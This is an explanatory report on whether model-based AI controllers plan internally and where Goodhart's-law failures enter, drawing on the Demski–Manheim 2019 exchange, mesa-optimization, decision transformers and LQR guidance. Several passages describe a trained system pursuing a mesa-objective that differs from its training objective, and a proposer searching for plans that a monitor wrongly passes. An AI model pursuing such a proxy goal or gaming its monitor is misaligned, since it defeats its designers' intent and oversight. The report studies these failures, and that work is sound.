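# Does a model-based AI controller plan internally, and where can Goodhart failures enter it?

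## Selection, control, internal planning and Goodhart's law

A controller, such as a thermostat or an aircraft's autopilot, senses its surroundings and acts on them to bring about some result. Some controllers go straight from a reading to an action by a fixed rule. Others use a model to predict what will follow from an action. A controller with a model may plan, meaning that it compares several possible actions and takes the one with the best forecast. In a 2019 exchange with David Manheim, Abram Demski guessed that this is very likely true of any controller that reasons from a model or contains an explicit statement of what it should achieve. If he was right, Goodhart's law (roughly, that a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimises for it) would apply to the planning inside such a controller rather than to the controller as a whole, and engineers could look for the failure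 there.

### Selection and control

Demski drew the distinction behind this guess a little earlier, in *Selection vs Control* (2019). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had proposed measuring an optimisation process by how small a target it hits in a space of possibilities. Demski objected that "space of possibilities" covers two very different things.

His example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard algorithm for problems such as finding good weights for a neural network (the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does). The algorithm builds a complete candidate, gets a score for it, alters it and tries again, accepting some changes for the worse early on to avoid getting stuck. After many rounds it outputs a single answer. It can build any candidate at any time, one candidate's score does not depend on which candidates came before, and only the quality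 of the final output matters. The crudest selection process is a filter that lets some things through and stops others. Natural selection is far more powerful because it filters repeatedly.

His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and steers with actuators. It flies only one path, so it cannot try several and keep the best. Each correction affects both how close to the target it will end up and which corrections it can make later. It gets some feedback in flight, but the full result comes only after it can no longer change course.

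This makes selection and control hard to measure on one scale. With simulated annealing, an observer can list the candidates, inspect the scoring function and compare the output with a randomly chosen candidate. For the missile, the observer must first decide what else it might have done, what an unoptimised missile would look like, and even what it is aiming at, because the missile need not contain any representation of a goal.

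Demski tried several ways of making the distinction between selection and control exact, and found a counterexample to each. Accurate feedback doesn't separate the two, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, while stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, selects using noisy scores. Whether earlier choices change the later options doesn't separate them either. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with fixed odds has the same options on every pull, but this is still a control problem because the gambler keeps each win and loss. The closest fit was the distinction in computer science between offline algorithms, where only the final result counts, and online algorithms, where every step counts, but evolution is a selection process that runs online. Demski came to think that the terms may distinguish kinds of analysis more than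 kinds of object, and said he was "still somewhat confused".

### From bottle cap to chess program

Demski also gave a ladder of examples. At the bottom is a bottle cap, which has no meaningful sensors or actuators and does one job very predictably. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. Actual thermostats store a target temperature, but one can imagine a similar device with so many sensors and actuators, connected in such complicated ways, that no single part holds the target. Demski thinks of plants this way, because they achieve complicated things in complicated environments with no apparent representation of a target. A guided missile may have a simple model of the world to track what it is chasing, but he supposed that it steers by explicit formulae rather than by search, though he was not sure about real missiles. The chess program, at the top, evaluates a great many moves.

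The bottle cap example was a reply to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which had appeared shortly before. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans, policies or the like for elements that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, not on how its behaviour looks from outside. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Plants are not optimizers either, since they carry out heuristics that evolution selected beforehand. A missile that steers by formula would also fail the test.

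Training a neural network is also a search, through possible weights, so Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer. If the trained network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer (they take "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion its search uses to score options is its mesa-objective. Programmers don't write the mesa-objective, and it may differ from the objective used in training. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may head for the doors, or it may competently head for the red objects instead.

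Demski worried that this definition leaves out powerful controllers that do no searching. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search gives a system enough structure to pursue a coherent objective, but said in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

### One process inside another

The chess program belongs to both of Demski's categories. Playing a game is control, because each move counts and the program can't take it back. But the program chooses each move by selection. It searches a tree of its own possible moves, the opponent's replies and its replies to those. It gives the positions at the ends of the branches approximate scores, works those scores back to the current position and picks the move that comes out best. Discarding the rest of the tree has no effect on the game.

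We can then judge a chess program's search by whether it finds moves that rate highly within the program's model of the game, and the program itself by whether it wins. Demski compares these two standards to a map and the territory, and thinks that people who conflate selection and control confuse the two. Chess is a mild case, because the program has the rules exactly right and can be wrong only in how it rates positions or what it expects its opponent to do. A robot's model of its own arm can also be wrong about what an action will do.

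Search can also happen before the controller runs, rather than inside it. Engineers often train a robot's neural network in a physics simulation by trying huge numbers of small changes to the weights, and the finished network may then act without searching. It therefore helps to distinguish design time, when people or algorithms build and train the controller, from run time, when it acts. Control can also happen inside a search. A clever search algorithm has to choose which candidate to test next, and this is a small control problem because each test uses computing time that can't be recovered.

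### Model, utility function, planning

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (training agents by reward) gives the usual definition of a model in the chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*. A model is anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. Given a state and an action, it returns the next state and reward, or a set of possible ones with their probabilities.

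Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) uses two automated taxis to show the advantage of having a model. The first has a rule to brake when the car in front shows its brake lights. Its designer worked out the right response in advance, and the taxi only applies it. The second predicts that the car in front will slow down and that braking will avoid a collision. When it starts to rain, the second taxi can revise its estimate of how well its brakes work, and all the relevant behaviour changes with it, whereas someone has to rewrite many of the first taxi's rules.

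A utility function takes an outcome and returns a number for how good it is. Russell and Norvig point out that any rational agent can be *described* as if it had a utility function, but whether it *possesses* one, as a working part that scores represented outcomes, depends on how it is built. They add that an agent with an explicit utility function "may have to compare the utilities" of different courses of action. Demski makes a similar guess, but says "very likely" rather than "may".

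Internal planning is a selection process inside a controller. At run time, the controller compares two or more candidate actions or plans by their predicted outcomes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same test. Under that test, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. The agent does not need a separate, built-in model, as long as it makes the predictions somehow.

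Sutton and Barto use "planning" more widely, for any computation that uses a model to produce or improve a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Their Dyna agents practise on simulated steps between real ones, then act on the values they have stored. Two of their maze experiments show how a wrong model affects such an agent. In the first, the short path to the goal closed after 1,000 steps. The agents ran into the new barrier, wandered behind it for a while and then found the other route. In the second, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, and two of the three agents never found it. Their models didn't include the shortcut, so the more they planned, the less likely they were to explore and find it. An overly optimistic model leads the agent to where the error will show, while an overly pessimistic one can stay wrong permanently.

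### Where search shades into formula

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski pointed out that "search" is hard to define and laid out a continuum from brute force to pure memory. Take the problem of finding the angle that throws a ball farthest over level ground. Brute force would simulate every angle from 0 to 90 degrees and keep the best. A heuristic search would try a few angles and look more closely around the promising ones. Newton's method would start from a guess, use the slope and curvature of the distance at that point to find a better one, and repeat. Calculus needs no guesses. Ignoring the air, the distance is *v*² sin(2θ)/*g*, where *v* is the speed of the throw, θ the angle and *g* gravitational acceleration, and its derivative is zero at the best angle, 45 degrees. Closer to pure memory is a decision tree, which checks one or two conditions, such as whether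 there is a headwind, and returns an angle. Last is a lookup table that stores the answer to every case. Complete tables are mostly a thought experiment because they can be impossibly large; Russell and Norvig put the one for chess at about 35¹⁰⁰ entries.

Brute force and heuristic search count as internal planning when a controller runs them on its own actions. The table, the tree and calculus do not, although calculus uses both a model (the formula for the distance) and an objective (make the distance large). Newton's method is hard to classify because it goes through a series of candidates but computes each from the last and never has to compare two. A program that has learned a value for every move and plays the move with the highest value is also hard to classify. It compares candidates, but the work of predicting where they lead was done during training.

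This report draws the line at the comparison of candidates because Demski's guess concerns selection, which requires candidates to select from. Another line would be better for other purposes. Demski himself proposed drawing none, arguing that two equally effective systems with the wrong aim are equally worrying however they compute. He also noted that a calculus-like method can still combine knowledge of a goal with knowledge of the world, which may be what matters for some dangers. *Optimisation* (Raymond Douglas, 2026) instead distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions from behaviour shaped by past selection. It classes tree search in the game Connect Four as prediction, where Demski would call it selection. *Optimization*, a reference entry that Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, treats optimisation as "a viewpoint we take on a process".

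### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to steer with it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) generalise the idea in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Someone wants to achieve a goal *G* but can only work with a proxy *M*, a measure that has so far correlated with *G*. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising *M* breaks the relationship between the two. The paper describes four ways this can happen, which Garrabrant first set out in *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

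*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy *M* is the goal *G* plus random error *X*, picking the highest *M* also tends to pick a high *X*. If *G* and *X* are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, a candidate four points above average on the proxy will be, on average, only two points above average on the goal. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person would probably play worse than the best player, who is shorter. This type is the hardest to avoid, but Garrabrant also thinks it is the most benign, because the candidate with the highest *M* still has the highest expected *G*.

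*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range in which people observed its relationship to the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball.

*Causal* Goodhart is the mistake of acting on a proxy that does not cause the goal, like taking up basketball to grow taller. The action can also break a relationship that held before. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses a model of wind speed to place windmills, but builds so many that they change the wind.

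*Adversarial* Goodhart needs a second party with aims of its own, such as the hopeful player who lies about his height.

Noise and unfamiliar extremes can cause Goodhart failures whenever someone selects by a proxy, even if the selection changes nothing in the world. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, and Garrabrant's test for it is whether the problem goes away when one only picks cases where the proxy is already high. A controller with an internal planner both selects and intervenes, because it chooses a plan and then carries it out. The planner's proxy is the forecast score, which is the utility function applied to the model's predictions, so a fault in either the function or the model can corrupt it. An overoptimistic forecast for one plan among thousands is harmless unless the planner chooses that plan, but a search for the highest score is likely to find it. *Principles of Robot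 Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, accordingly warns that errors in a learned model are particularly troublesome once an optimisation process uses that model.

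## The rocket exchange of 2019: the argument and its exceptions

Demski posted *Selection vs Control* on the forum LessWrong on 2 June 2019. Between 2 July and 12 August, David Manheim, who had written the paper on Goodhart's law with Garrabrant, published four posts there in which he asked whether selection and control are open to the same Goodhart failures. Demski's answer, in the comments under the third post, includes his guess about internal planning. Manheim said he was writing to clear up his own confusion, and Demski called his own remarks "vague and fuzzy and only weakly endorsed".

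### Designing, testing and flying a rocket

Manheim's running example is a rocket that takes people to the Moon. Engineers start with simplified mathematical models to settle basic questions, such as whether to send one craft or a rocket with a separate lander. These models are often smooth enough that the engineers can solve for the best option without searching through the alternatives. Manheim called this direct solution and added it as a third category to Demski's selection and control. Next, the engineers simulate many designs and flight paths and keep the best, which is selection. Then they build real rockets and test them, often to destruction, returning to the simulation after each test. The flight itself is pure control.

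The guidance system must compute quickly during the flight, so Manheim expected it to use simplified physics and a method closer to direct solution than to simulation. It only fires the engines to stay near a path that the engineers chose, and it can't decide to orbit twice instead of once before landing. A more capable system might correct its own model. If the engines gave only 98 per cent of the expected thrust, for example, it could use the lower figure from then on. Manheim thought giving a controller more freedom was dangerous, but perhaps necessary in complicated surroundings.

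Manheim thought the main difference between selection and control was the consequences of a trial. In selection, a simulated crash uses some computing time, and even a real test rocket has almost no lasting effect on the world. A controller can only find out what a situation is like by getting into it, and it may not be able to get out. Manheim thought this was also why people expect an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, to be safer than one that acts. He added that this safety disappears if the oracle is powerful and people rely on its answers, because they then make the irreversible changes themselves.

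He went through the Goodhart types with this in mind. Regressional failure can occur whenever the measure and the goal differ. A search for the path that uses least fuel might find a slingshot around the Sun that burns or crushes the astronauts, and a search for the best shape might find a hull with no room for people. (This use of "regressional" is broader than the original definition, which concerns random noise, because the measure here leaves out something important.) Extremal failure comes from the model, either because it is too crude for the designs the search has reached or because the world works differently there. Engineers who cut weight ruthlessly to make a rocket cheaper may create a structural weakness that shows up only in conditions they never tested.

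Manheim explained causal failure with the example of someone trying to fill a cup. Filling it until it overflows is an extremal failure, while moving it next to a wall to catch more water and breaking it against the wall is a causal one. Breaking the cup doesn't take much optimisation, only an action that disturbs something success depended on.

Manheim concluded that regressional and extremal failures are especially bad for selection and may matter less for control, while causal failures matter most for control. The guidance system pursues a narrow goal that the engineers have already chosen, so it has little chance to discover a strange path around the Sun. But every burn changes the rocket's situation, and nobody can reset it. If a burn has an effect that the model left out, the system goes on optimising with a model that no longer applies. Manheim allowed that causal failures can also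 occur during selection, since engineers who launch enough test rockets may leave so much debris in orbit that it endangers later tests. He left adversarial failures out to keep the example simple.

### Demski's reply

Demski went further and tentatively suggested applying Goodhart's law only to selection, perhaps with an exception for causal failure. He argued that all the types of Goodhart failure require a system that is clearly optimising a proxy, and that a controller may have no identifiable proxy.

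Demski considered two kinds of controller that might seem to be exceptions. The first contains an explicit utility function, and he couldn't think why it would need one "unless it was internally implementing a selection process", such as a planning algorithm. The second reasons from a model, and he thought it "very likely that it is doing selection-style planning". In both cases, he said, Goodhart's law applies to the selection inside the controller.

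### From a utility function to a search

Suppose a lander's computer contains a function that gives a soft landing near the chosen site 90 points and a hard landing far away 20. These scores don't specify which engine to fire. To choose an action with the function, another part of the system has to work out how at least two actions would score and take the better one. A controller that follows a rule such as "if you are left of the path, thrust right" doesn't need such a function, because the error itself determines the correction. A function that grades whole outcomes is therefore a sign that something compares them.

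The inference also needs a model, although Demski doesn't say so. The function scores landings, so to compare two burns at 2,000 metres, the controller must predict where each one leads. A controller can do without predictions only if it can try actions out and tolerate the bad results. A motorised aerial can, because a bad position means only a second of poor reception. It can turn a few degrees, measure the signal and keep turning the same way if the reception has improved. It has an explicit score and compares results, but those results come from real movements, so it does not plan internally by the definition used here.

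Demski's argument relies on his being able to think of only one use for a utility function. That is good evidence about a machine whose designers include only the parts it needs, but weaker evidence about one that has leftover parts or uses the function for something else.

One such job is training. In reinforcement learning, programmers write a reward function, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make rewarded actions more likely. As Douglas notes in *Optimisation*, this can produce a system that acts in ways that earn reward without the system wanting reward as such. The reward function may still sit in the same code as the finished network, but programmers could delete it and the network would act exactly as before. (The network is then an amortised policy, which stores the results of earlier optimisation.)

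The function may also only monitor the controller, for instance by displaying a score at mission control, or it may stop the controller by shutting down the engine when the score falls below a fixed limit. Stopping the controller is closer to planning, but checking one score against a limit isn't enough. The computer is planning with two candidates if it predicts the outcomes of continuing and aborting and chooses the better one.

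A monitor can still introduce selection indirectly. Suppose it blocks any plan with a predicted score below 70, and another part of the system keeps proposing plans until one passes. Neither part compares plans, but together they search for one that the monitor will pass, and they may find one that passes only because the monitor scored it too high.

### From a model to a search

A model alone doesn't determine which action to take. The most straightforward way to choose one is to run the model on several actions and compare the results. An engineer can do this with almost any model, even one far too complicated to solve mathematically, because it only requires running the model. Demski had already written in *Selection vs Control* that putting search inside a controller is the best way we know of to build very powerful ones. That observation about the engineering of the time makes the guess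 more plausible for a powerful controller than for a simple one.

The same essay also gives a counterexample, a guided missile that has a model but probably steers by formula. Demski published this eight weeks before Manheim's third post, so the "very likely" in that post was presumably deliberate. A model makes search easy to add and useful, but not necessary.

Observing a controller's behaviour won't settle the matter either. A reviewer of the essay who had studied numerical optimisation and control systems pointed out that a robot built around one strategy can emulate a robot built around another. The reviewer found the distinction more useful for widening the range of systems one might expect than for narrowing it.

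How likely a trained network is to use search is disputed. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that search is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour, so a training process that favours compact solutions may favour search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from August 2022, argues against this. It claims that the programs gradient descent finds in realistic settings are much less likely to involve search than people commonly believe, though it admits that nobody really knows what those programs are like. The essay uses "search" in the same sense as Demski's "selection" and treats it as a matter of degree, so a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best. The likelihood of search therefore depends partly on whether the controller was engineered or trained. An engineer who writes a general-purpose model will probably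 write a search to go with it, but a training process could find some other way of using what it has learned.

### Models without a search

Both inferences fail when a controller solves for its action directly. It can use a model and an objective but compute the action by formula, without comparing candidates, just as calculus can give the best throwing angle.

A controller that solves directly for its actions can still fail if its model is wrong. The formula gives the best action for the rocket in the model, which may be a bad action if the real rocket behaves differently. Manheim worried about this in his fourth post, because such a controller can't check whether the parameters its designers selected still make sense, so a sudden change in how the world works could have particularly nasty effects.

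His category is loose. In the same post he classifies the part of a chess program that plays out possible continuations as direct optimisation, because a separate learned function does the evaluating. Demski counts chess search as a central case of selection. If the test is whether the system as a whole compares candidate moves, Demski's classification is right, and direct solution covers only cases where a formula replaces the comparison.

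A controller may also use its model only to work out what is happening now. A missile's sensor gives noisy readings, and a cloud may briefly hide the target. The missile can predict where the target should be from its last known position and speed, then combine that prediction with the next reading into an estimate between the two. A fixed rule turns the estimate into a steering command. The missile repeatedly predicts the target's position, but it never predicts what would happen if it steered left instead of right. The thrust correction in Manheim's rocket could work the same way, with the new figure of 98 per cent going straight into a formula.

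Errors in such a model do harm, but no search selects for them. If the missile's estimate is 10 metres too far to the left, the missile steers 10 metres too far to the left. A planner's search, by contrast, tends to pick the plan that the model's errors overrate the most.

### Goals as targets

In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Richard Ngo suggests thinking of goals more as pictures than as scores. His goal-models are the same kind of thing as models of the world, except that they represent how an agent wants the world to be. He calls the idea "fairly inchoate", partly because he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is.

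A utility function must assign a number to every state of the world, so it usually depends on simple features, such as how much of each good people consume. An architect with a great cathedral in mind has a detailed idea of one outcome, but may have no sensible way to score all the others. *On Goal-Models* links this contrast to Demski's distinction. A rocket locked on to a target keeps checking whether it is on course and correcting, without calculating how bad it would be to miss on one side or the other.

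Such a rocket has a goal without a utility function, so the first of Demski's inferences doesn't apply to it. The second may still apply if the rocket has a model. Ngo thinks steering by correction makes most sense close to the goal. A chief executive may just try to keep a company on a steady upward course, but a schoolchild who wants to become a chief executive has to compare plans by how likely they are to work. The rocket also needs to select a target before it can aim at one, and a target is easy to turn into a score. If an engineer has the rocket predict where five different burns would take it and choose the one that ends nearest the target, the distance to the target serves as a utility function.

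Ngo then suggests that control may return at the highest level, because people choose plans that fit their self-image and keep adjusting their lives to maintain it. A commenter objected that the schoolchild's choice was already control in Demski's sense, because the child gets only one career. The commenter's example of something closer to selection was a dancer who learns half a dozen dances and performs them all for a coach, who picks one. Both descriptions fit the child, who selects among imagined careers and then lives through one, just as a chess program selects among possible moves and then plays one.

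Another commenter offered the decision transformer as an exception. Programmers train a model on recordings of agents acting, such as Atari games, until it can predict what comes next. They then add to its input that the player goes on to win, and carry out the action it predicts for the player. The resulting program plays decently and takes little compute to run. It has no utility function, and there may be no way to extract a probability of winning from it. It has a model and something like a goal, but it gets its action directly from a prediction, without comparing the outcomes of different actions.

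According to the commenter, a decision transformer doesn't reliably pick the action most likely to lead to the outcome it was given. It can also mistake correlation for cause. Suppose the recordings show experts who knew which of two doors was safe. Whenever an expert opened the left door, it was safe. A model that imitates the experts without having their information may open the left door at random and then predict that it is safe, as if its own choice were evidence. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) calls errors of this type auto-suggestive delusions.

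The paper also defines predictor-policy incoherence, which is roughly a failure to account for the agent's own later actions. The model bases its predictions of future moves on the players in the recordings, so the agent may avoid a strong opening because those players usually wasted it, or choose one that only they could have followed up. The researchers trained decision transformers on simple games and found both delusions and incoherence. Retraining the models on their own output reduced both. The researchers also proved that repeating such retraining eliminates the delusions, reduces the incoherence and leads in the limit to an optimal policy.

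The commenter mentioned a different fix, which is to search the tree of possible futures. The program would in effect have to do this search to correct the predictions about its own future actions completely, and the search can take a lot of computation. So a controller can have a model and a goal and skip the search, but it may play worse, and its designers can then improve it with either more training or search at run time. This supports Demski's guess for controllers under strong pressure to perform well, but only where training can't achieve the same improvement with less computation.

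### What Goodhart's law needs

Demski next argued that if a controller does contain a search, Goodhart's law applies to that search, because it optimises a definite measure. An engineer can open the program and find the function that ranks the candidates. Demski admitted that whether this function is the true goal or only a proxy for it is still a matter of interpretation, and the answer may depend on why somebody set the system up.

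In a controller with no search, even the measure may be a matter of interpretation. Suppose a heat-seeking missile follows a flare and misses the aircraft. One observer says the missile was trying to hit the aircraft and heat was a bad proxy, while another says it was trying to reach the hottest object and succeeded. There may be nothing inside the missile to show which is right. Demski more bluntly called a control system "all anthropomorphism".

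There may also be two plausible answers, because a controller's machine code might contain a utility function that differs from the purpose its builders had in mind. Demski called this "simple value misalignment" and doubted that it was a Goodhart failure. In his fourth post, Manheim agreed that the term was correct but suspected that the disagreement was mostly about terminology. A commenter there showed how easily the function and the purpose can differ, using the example of a controller that relies on a thermometer on the floor when its designer meant the temperature at a thermometer on the wall.

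The distinction matters, however, because the two problems need different tests. If the lander's function scores ordinary hard landings highly, it is wrong before any search begins, and an engineer can discover this by scoring a few typical landings. Those checks won't reveal the problem if the function ranks typical landings correctly and fails only on unusual landings that a search finds. In that case, optimisation separates the measure from the goal, as described by Goodhart's law.

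### Four places for an error

A planner, such as a lander that considers a thousand sequences of burns and carries out one, can fail in any of four parts. The generator proposes candidates, the model predicts their outcomes, the utility function scores those outcomes, and the comparison selects a candidate.

If the candidate generator leaves out all the good sequences, the lander picks the best of the bad ones. This is a failure but not a Goodhart failure, since the lander's measure may be perfectly accurate. The generator also limits how far the search can go. Manheim's guidance system was safe from the slingshot around the Sun because it never considered a new path. A generator that offers more unusual candidates gives the search more chances to find a mistake in the model or the utility function. The length of the search is a poor guide to this danger because, as one participant in the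 discussion of Manheim's second post pointed out, a long search may only mean that the problem is hard or the method inefficient.

The model may predict a soft landing where there will be a crash. It might describe the engines well at ordinary thrust and badly near their limit, so that the search tends to select burns near the limit, where the forecasts are too optimistic. Or the predictions may all be right and the utility function may leave something out, like the heat and acceleration in Manheim's slingshot. Better data about the engines could correct the first fault but not the second, because there the planner already predicts the outcome correctly and gives it the wrong score.

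Errors in the comparison are less obvious. Suppose 900 of the thousand sequences are familiar ones worth 52 points each, and the forecasts for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The other 100 are exotic and worth only 40 points each, and their forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10. The model is right on average about both groups. But if the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest forecast will average about 58 among the familiar sequences and about 65 among the exotic ones. A planner that picks the highest forecast will therefore nearly always choose an exotic sequence and get 40 points when it could have had 52. Garrabrant's reason for thinking regressional failure is benign holds when the noise is the same for every candidate, but here the exotic forecasts are noisier. The comparison should mark down uncertain forecasts to correct for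 this.

Manheim's fourth post adds that the designers also have a model, which they used to choose the controller and which may differ from the one inside it. The controller may treat something as constant that the designers know varies, and so make a mistake they could have avoided. Or it may be cleverer than the designers and find a way around what they foresaw. Manheim used self-driving cars to show how the two models can correct each other. The cars gather data on the road, the company uses it to improve a shared model, and the cars get the improved model.

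### Causal failure and Demski's retreat

Demski had left a possible exception for causal failure, which he tried to explain in the same comment. He thought causal failure affects selection only when the selection is part of a controller, where it is a kind of model error. A search that never leads to action can't break a causal link in the world. A controller that carries out the winning plan can break one, and its model will have failed to predict the break. For example, the person who broke the cup planned to catch more water but didn't account for the wall.

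Manheim's debris example fits this account better than it may seem to. The engineers meant their launches only as trials, but each launch also affected the world, so once the debris began to matter, the test programme had become partly a control problem. Manheim attributed the failure to its irreversibility and Demski to the bad prediction. A planner chooses the harmful action because it predicts badly, and the harm is so great because it can't be undone.

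Causal failure can also occur in a controller with no search, as Demski's exception allows. *Goodhart Taxonomy* defines it as a proxy rising by a route that doesn't go through the goal, and the definition doesn't mention models or searches. Suppose a builder mounts a thermostat, which has no model and does no search, directly above a radiator. The radiator heats the thermostat, which registers 20 degrees and switches the heating off while the room is still cold. This fits the definition because the thermostat's own action affects the reading directly, so the reading no longer tracks the room's temperature.

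Manheim replied that he agreed that any gap between intention and outcome in a control system is an alignment problem, and that this makes overoptimisation different there. He thought causal failures were particularly important in this setting. He also strongly endorsed "how weak and fuzzy this is", since confusion was the reason for writing the posts.

Demski then said he already wanted to "back off" from the claim that the four categories don't apply to controllers, though he still found it more complicated to apply them there. He explained that in selection, the system can access a proxy but not the true value, so it is clear what it means to point the system at the wrong thing. He treated wireheading, where an agent interferes with its own reward signal, as a separate case because it only makes sense if the agent has partial access to the true value. He did not take back either inference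 about planning. A controller with a model or a utility function may still be very likely to have a search inside, even if Goodhart's law also applies to controllers without one.

### Is prediction itself selection?

In May 2026 a commenter on *Optimisation*, Douglas's essay on prediction and past selection, brought up Demski's essay and asked whether prediction is itself internal selection, since we consider different hypotheses and keep the ones that fit best. If so, any controller that makes predictions would contain a selection process, which could make the guess true almost by definition.

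One participant replied that a predictive optimiser is defined by having beliefs about external reality. It may also have other parts, such as learning or planning algorithms, and those can be selective. Another participant thought that predictive optimisation is often a kind of internal selection. Neither said that it always is.

The question conflates selecting a hypothesis about what is true with selecting an action to carry out. Only selecting an action is internal planning. A missile could keep 500 estimates of its target's position, score each by how well it fits the latest readings, and steer by a fixed rule towards the best one. It would be selecting among hypotheses without planning. Other missiles might calculate a single estimate by formula, and so predict without selecting anything.

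The missile with 500 guesses could still suffer from Goodhart's law. It uses how well a guess fits the readings as a proxy for how close that guess is to the target's true position. With noisy readings and enough guesses, the best-fitting guess may rank first because it happens to match the noise. This is a regressional failure in the missile's estimate of where the target is now, and it can send the missile off course even though the missile never compares ways to steer.

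## Rocket guidance by formula: a model and a cost without a search

For decades real homing missiles steered by formula, as Demski had supposed. Their usual rule, proportional navigation, relies on a fact familiar to sailors, that two ships will collide if one stays on the same bearing from the other as they get closer. To hit its target, a missile turns whenever the target's bearing drifts. It calculates its sideways acceleration as *N* × *V* × *ω*, without comparing turning left with turning right. Here *ω* is how fast the line of sight to the target rotates, *V* is the speed at which the gap closes, and *N* is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the gap closes at 1,000 metres per second, the line of sight rotates by 0.01 radians per second and *N* is 4, the missile accelerates sideways at 40 metres per second squared, about four times gravity.

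*Basic Principles of Homing Guidance* (Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd, 2010) describes proportional navigation as reliable and robust over fifty years of use. According to its companion article, *Modern Homing Missile Guidance Theory and Techniques* (2010), doubts arose in the mid-1970s, when engineers began to expect targets that could outmanoeuvre it. By then they could turn to optimal control theory, which derives a controller from a model and a cost. Under simplifying assumptions about how the missile and target move, proportional navigation is the optimal pursuit strategy. So a rule that contains no model or cost can still give the same action as a controller derived from them.

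Such a rule doesn't contradict Demski's guess, which concerns only controllers that contain a model or a utility function. A controller that contains both but doesn't compare options is a harder case for the guess.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, is a standard method of optimal control. Its model is linear, meaning that the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action. Its cost is quadratic, meaning that it adds up squared errors and squared control effort. (A cost is a utility function with the sign reversed.)

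Let *x* be a rocket's distance in metres to one side of its planned path, and let *u* be the sideways correction it makes in one time step. The model is *x*′ = *x* + *u*, where *x*′ is the distance after the step. The cost of each step is *x*² + *u*², so being off course and using the thrusters both increase it. The controller has to keep the total cost over all future steps as low as possible.

Starting twice as far away doubles every correction and quadruples the total cost, so the lowest possible total cost from *x* must be a fixed multiple *P* of *x*². The best correction is the *u* that minimises *u*² + *P*(*x* + *u*)². Setting the derivative to zero gives *u* = −*x* × *P*/(1 + *P*). Substituting this into the total cost gives *x*² × (1 + *P*/(1 + *P*)), which must equal *Px*². This simplifies to *P*² = *P* + 1, so *P* is 1.618 and the gain, *P*/(1 + *P*), is 0.618. In every state, the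 controller multiplies its error by −0.618 to get the correction.

From 10 metres, the formula gives a correction of −6.18. The model predicts that 3.82 metres will remain and that the total cost will be 161.8. An exhaustive search of the same model would add up the forecast costs for each correction it tried. It would get 261.8 for doing nothing, 165.5 for −5 and 163.6 for −7, and would also arrive at −6.18.

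A real rocket needs several numbers to describe its state, such as position and velocity in each direction, so *A* and *B* in the model *x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu* become matrices, as do the cost weights *Q* and *R*. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of the equation for *P*, known as the Riccati equation:

*P* = *A*ᵀ*PA* − *A*ᵀ*PB*(*R* + *B*ᵀ*PB*)⁻¹*B*ᵀ*PA* + *Q*

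The gain is *K* = (*B*ᵀ*PB* + *R*)⁻¹*B*ᵀ*PA*, and the action is always −*Kx*.

If engineers solve this equation before launch and load only the number 0.618 into the flight computer, the computer contains neither the model nor the cost, and the rocket is no better a counterexample than a thermostat. But they could instead load the equation and have the computer measure the strength of the thrusters in flight and solve for a new gain. That controller holds a model and a cost and derives its actions from them at run time, without comparing any actions. Computers often solve the Riccati equation by repetition. For example, starting from *P* = 1 and repeatedly replacing *P* with 1 + *P*/(1 + *P*) gives 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615, approaching 1.618. Each of these numbers is an estimate of the same cost, so the computer is still not comparing plans, and neither of Demski's inferences holds for this controller.

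### A thruster four times too strong

Suppose the real thrusters push four times as hard as the model assumes. Each step then multiplies *x* by 1 − 4 × 0.618, or −1.47. The rocket swings from 10 metres to −14.7, then 21.7, then −31.9. A planner that searched the same model at every step would choose the same corrections, so the rocket would swing in the same way.

Both the bad model and the optimisation contribute to the failure. A more sluggish controller, with a gain of 0.3, is clearly worse by the model's forecasts, with a total cost of 214 from 10 metres instead of the "optimal" controller's 162. With the real thrusters, however, it multiplies the error by −0.2 at each step and brings the rocket back to its path at a total cost of 114, while the "optimal" controller, which minimises the forecast cost, has an actual cost that grows without limit. The forecast cost is the proxy here, and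 the actual cost is the goal.

This looks like Goodhart's law, closest to the causal type, because the model is wrong about what an action does. Yet the controller never compared two candidates. Demski placed the law in the selection process inside a controller, but this example suggests that it applies wherever a controller optimises a proxy, whether by search or by algebra.

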